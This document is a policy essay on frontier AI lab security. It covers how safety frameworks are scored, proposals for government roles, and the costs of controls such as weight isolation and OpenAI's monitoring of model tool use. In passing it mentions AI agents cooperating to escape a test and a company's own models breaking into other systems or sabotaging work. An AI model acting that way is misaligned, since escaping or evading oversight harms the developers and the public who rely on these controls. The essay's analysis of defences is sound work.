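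A company can use one document for both laws because their requirements overlap. METR (2025) traced the contents of a typical framework to their legal sources. It interprets the EU code as requiring companies to describe how they will meet the commitments on mitigating risk, which include security.

The review that gave one developer 0% for its containment thresholds assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of scientific knowledge.

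The reviewers found several kinds of vagueness:

- Companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.
- Thresholds depended on words like "severe" that nobody had defined, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.
- Companies often promised to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance.
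- Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise.

Some companies had also weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. The scores are based on documents, so a company with strong security but a badly written framework would score poorly. They also predate enforcement of the EU rules. Vagueness is a serious weakness in a document that a regulator is supposed to enforce, though some may be sensible when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do.

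### Who should choose the attacker?

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that the security of frontier laboratories is a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. IFP (2025), a US think tank, had earlier described the industry's underinvestment in security against state attackers as a "clear market failure". The case is stronger because models improve much faster than anyone can build secure data centres, as War on the Rocks (2025) pointed out.

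Many of the proposals ask governments to help AI companies as well as regulate them. Governments have intelligence about foreign operations that companies can't buy, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants them to share it. IFP notes that a leading laboratory may depend on billions of lines of code, and it wants the National Security Agency (NSA) to share its methods for finding flaws in software. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the NSA look for threats at developers and data centres that volunteer. It also proposes a small pilot project to find out whether advanced protections for running models are feasible and what they cost, which would give both sides of the argument evidence they lack.

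Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests first requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their models, then tightening the requirements as models become more capable. Companies that refused to comply would not be allowed to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This would be a much stronger incentive than a $1 million fine, since a frontier developer can't work without the chips.

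Opponents of heavy regulation argue that companies already have strong reasons to act responsibly because they also want to avoid technical disasters and Chinese dominance. RAND studied seven US compliance regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It supports a role for government but warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out. Applying rules only to the largest developers, as SB 53 does with its main duties, reduces the risk to small firms but does not lower the cost to large ones.

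The claim about incentives is weak, since a firm's own losses can be a small part of the damage from a theft. The case for leaving methods to firms is better, because their engineers know the systems and detailed rules become outdated. A regulator that had fixed its list of controls in 2024 would probably have left out the risk of hundreds of agents cooperating to escape from a test.

A company can know how to build a defence without being the right one to decide how strong an attacker the public needs it to stop. A law could specify that attacker and require a realistic test, while leaving the design of the defence to the developer. The government would then need officials who can judge the evidence, and OpenAI and Anthropic are already hiring from the intelligence agencies where such people work.

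## Are the stricter controls worth their cost?

If a law specified the kind of attacker a developer must be able to stop, the developer would have to pay for the controls, and no company has published the full cost of its own. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both tightened their security in a hurry in 2026. Both spent money on salaries and computing, but delay may have cost them more than either.

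### What the companies have paid

In April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. At an assumed $1 million a year per engineer, three months of their time would cost $37.5 million, or about 0.4% of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. This estimate excludes the value of the features they would otherwise have built and the cost of moving researchers from training new models to safeguards and security.

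Anthropic later postponed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a new model would raise revenue by 10% (an invented figure) and the pause delayed its release by the full six weeks, Anthropic would lose about $376 million in sales at its early 2026 rate, ten times the engineers' salaries.

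The delay may have set research back much less, because other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the pause postponed dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The estimate comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company was about to use those chips for later stages of training anyway.

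OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. The continuing expense is monitoring, which OpenAI estimates needs extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the work of running a model) that it monitors, with large differences between jobs. If monitored inference took up 40% of a cluster, monitoring it would need extra computing equal to 8% of the cluster. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) equated OpenAI's estimate with a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high for a cluster that also does other work.

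Restrictions can also waste fewer resources than they seem to, because chips and staff can be moved to other work. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to high-security research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads it analysed, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing as Astra-class models, and that total computing fell by only about 2%.

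The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* takes this as a sign that such a restriction does little to slow a company down. The shift is good for security because OpenAI's most dangerous model ran only where the controls were strongest, and few chips sat idle. But the researchers did some of their work with weaker models, and the figures don't measure how much that hurt their work.

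### What would isolation cost?

In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years and postponed its study of them by more than four months. It expected a larger and quicker benefit from assigning the same people to ordinary hardening. By October it had run real workloads in prototype environments to measure lost productivity, but it has not published the result. It has listed the controls that an isolated network would need and begun to install them.

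OpenAI took its frontier training offline within about four months of the break-in at Hugging Face, so isolating part of the work is feasible sooner than Anthropic feared. But OpenAI reconnects a model once employees start using it in their own jobs. Under the SL5 draft, the model would stay isolated even then, when it is most useful to the company. In mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agents' time for every workday of their own, so a rule that cuts agents off from the internet and most internal systems affects far more work than it would have in 2024. Nobody has shown that a frontier company can operate this way at close to its normal speed.

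The stricter controls would limit training across distant sites most, because the draft bars weight enclaves from connecting directly to each other. A developer with five equal sites could train its largest model on only a fifth of its chips. The other four sites could run finished models or train smaller ones, but the largest model would take about five times as long to train or have to be smaller. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the burden on everyday research, such as keeping lower-risk models outside the enclaves and using them to run experiments planned by the protected model.

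Compartmentalising information slows people down even when it requires no new buildings. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* summarises a 2025 *Financial Times* report on OpenAI's "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said, and some employees found the rules almost impossible to work with. OpenAI has since refined the rules. An anonymous complaint doesn't show how much they slowed work, but it is consistent with experts' warnings that AI researchers need to combine ideas from several teams.

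### If anyone can soon download a model as good

Critics of these costs can point out that a stolen model loses its special value once anyone can download an equally capable one. Several groups have measured how long that takes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks models can complete. The research group Epoch AI looked at hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

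| Estimate | What it compares with the best closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, on general benchmarks | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, on the same benchmarks | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models, by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

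Open models are also useful for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues find in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have made Anthropic a lot of money. OpenAI expects, in a plan for cybersecurity, that advanced hacking ability won't stay limited to a few American laboratories for long.

The size of the gap can decide whether a control is worth buying. The control in the earlier example costs $200 million and cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points. Suppose a stolen model does $1 billion of damage a month until open models catch up, and none afterwards. With a gap of three months, the control prevents an expected 0.05 × $3 billion = $150 million of damage, which is less than its price. With a gap of seven months, it prevents $350 million. The control breaks even at four months, so it would be worth buying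 if the gap matches Epoch AI's estimate for hacking, but not if it matches Raschka's estimate for the best open model. The damage figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a model's most dangerous skill matters more here than its average score.

The published gaps also start from models that customers can already use, but a thief may find a better one in the developer's storage. If someone copies a model three months before its release, a three-month gap becomes six months, and the expected benefit in the example rises from $150 million to $300 million. So the objection is strong for a model that has been on sale for half a year and weak for one that the company hasn't announced.

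The gap also depends on security. If Chinese developers built their open models partly on answers collected from Claude and ChatGPT, as US agencies allege, then better protection would have left those models further behind, and the small gap is not a reason to relax the controls. But it is unknown how much this practice, called distillation, helped them catch up. Chinese companies also do capable research themselves and might have come almost as close without copying.

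Supporters of strict security also argue that a few months matter a great deal in a race. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so one theft could erase it. Besides the model's answers, a thief would get the agents that now speed up research. But OpenAI reports that a human still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that agents did very little high-level planning. A thief without good researchers and plenty of chips would therefore gain much less than a rival laboratory would.

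A lead of months over open models also helps defenders. If a closed model finds flaws that no open model can yet find, software makers can fix them before criminals have an equal tool. OpenAI is responding to the spread of hacking ability by giving trusted defenders wider access to its models, which works better if attackers don't get the same model at the same time.

Much of the spending in 2026 had little to do with theft. OpenAI's 20% goes toward protection against its own models breaking into other people's systems. The availability of downloadable models doesn't reduce that danger, the risks to customers' data or the risk of sabotage.

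### What secrecy hides

When a company restricts access to its models, fewer people can check what it does with them. Some critics also worry about who ends up in control. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares today's AI market with the period when one company tried to own "the front door to the web". It describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Mozilla has long promoted open software, so it isn't a neutral judge, but people who rent a model do depend on its supplier, while those who own one can adapt it and keep it.

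Outsiders can scrutinise a developer's security without the developer publishing its weights or the details of its defences. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers be required to publish summaries of their tests for severe risks, and a risk report at least every six months. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have them describe their security publicly in outline and give a government agency the details on request. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants governments and industry to go further by placing evaluators inside each company and giving them roughly the access of an employee. Lifland disagrees with much of Amodei's plan but supports this part. Such an evaluator could confirm that a limit on outgoing data works without revealing to attackers how to get round it.

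These proposals come from a company that would be subject to them, and the dispute over OpenAI's pilot shows how much can depend on what "access" means in practice. They also don't replace ordinary employees who notice something wrong. If each person who knows about a project has an independent 1% chance of reporting serious misconduct, a project known to 200 people has about an 87% chance of at least one report. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 18%. The same calculation made giving 20 people access to the weights look risky, but here a smaller group harms the public by making misconduct less likely to be reported.

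A company can avoid much of this conflict by letting many people know what a model does and how the company uses it, while letting only a handful copy its files. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data therefore reduce scrutiny only slightly. Strict compartments around research reduce it much more because they work by keeping colleagues ignorant, so a company that adopts them has a stronger duty to admit outside evaluators and protect whistleblowers.

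None of this spreads power more widely. An evaluator may learn that a company is using an extraordinary model to get further ahead, but the company will still have the model. The SL5 draft is written for a company in roughly that position. Weak security is a poor remedy, because the company keeps its copy after a theft and the stolen copy goes to a spy service or a criminal group, which may never share it. Governments can share power more deliberately by limiting what a powerful company does, and developers can do so by publishing a model once they have judged the risk.

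### A firm that rents its model

A company with 200 employees might pay $100,000 a year to use someone else's model, mainly through an agent that reads and answers customers' email. Such a company has no model weights to protect. Its main risk is that the agent leaks a contract or deletes records, so it should spend its money on narrow permissions, strong logins, and a person's approval before the agent does anything irreversible.

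The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. An engineer spends a week restricting the agent's permissions, which costs $4,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a $500,000 leak from 3% to 1%, saving an expected $10,000 a year. Monitoring every action, at OpenAI's figure of 20%, would cost another $20,000 and save only $2,500 a year if it halved the remaining risk. The firm should instead keep a log and review the unusual cases. Full monitoring could be worth its cost for a hospital or a bank, which would lose far more from one leak.

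Similarly, the strict rules Anthropic set in August for organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards don't apply to customers who use a model with the safeguards on.

### A host of open-weight models

A hosting company downloads open-weight models and runs them for its customers. Such companies can be very large. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Since a thief could download the same files, hosts can leave out the bandwidth limits, vaults and two-person copying rules that a frontier developer needs to keep its weights secret.

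The host needs to know that its model files are the right ones. Checking the publisher's signature takes almost no effort, and if someone swaps in an altered model, every customer gets that model's answers. The two-person rule should apply to changes to the model in service. The host also has to keep customers' prompts separate, stop intruders from using its chips, and have a second site ready if the first one fails.

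Confidential computing may pay for itself here. In the tests described earlier, it slowed well-configured systems by 1–3% when they answered requests. A host that spends $100 million a year on computing would lose the equivalent of $1 million to $3 million, and could recover that from a few hospitals or law firms that wouldn't otherwise send their data. Some customers also upload private models they have trained further, and the host should restrict who can copy those weights, as a developer would.

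### A frontier developer

A company with the most capable models has reason to adopt nearly every kind of control, but not for every model. Blocking outgoing connections by default, removing standing access and requiring two people for each copy cause few employees long delays. These controls should be worthwhile immediately, because known failures often began with an overly broad permission or a wrong setting.

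Monitoring is harder to justify. If it adds 20% to the cost of inference, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on monitored inference would pay another $200 million. The developer can reduce that cost by choosing what to monitor, as OpenAI does. OpenAI requires its new monitoring for training and tests that give tools to models at or above the level of its Sol model, and for all tool use by the stronger Astra. It reserves its strictest security for Astra and for hacking-related work. It moved safety and alignment research into the hardened environments first, so that the controls wouldn't delay that research.

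Full isolation is worthwhile for an unreleased model that can break into well-defended systems or do much of its developer's research. Once open models can do the same things, the developer can end the isolation and use the enclave for a newer model, because secrecy then protects little except the techniques that the weights might reveal. The developer therefore needs room for only one or two models at the highest security level.

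Shielding and secure chips take years to arrange, so a developer has to start on them before it decides whether to cut off its network. Most of the lost productivity begins only when it does cut the network off. The developer can therefore pay for a shielded hall in its next data centre now and leave the network connected until it has a model that needs isolation.
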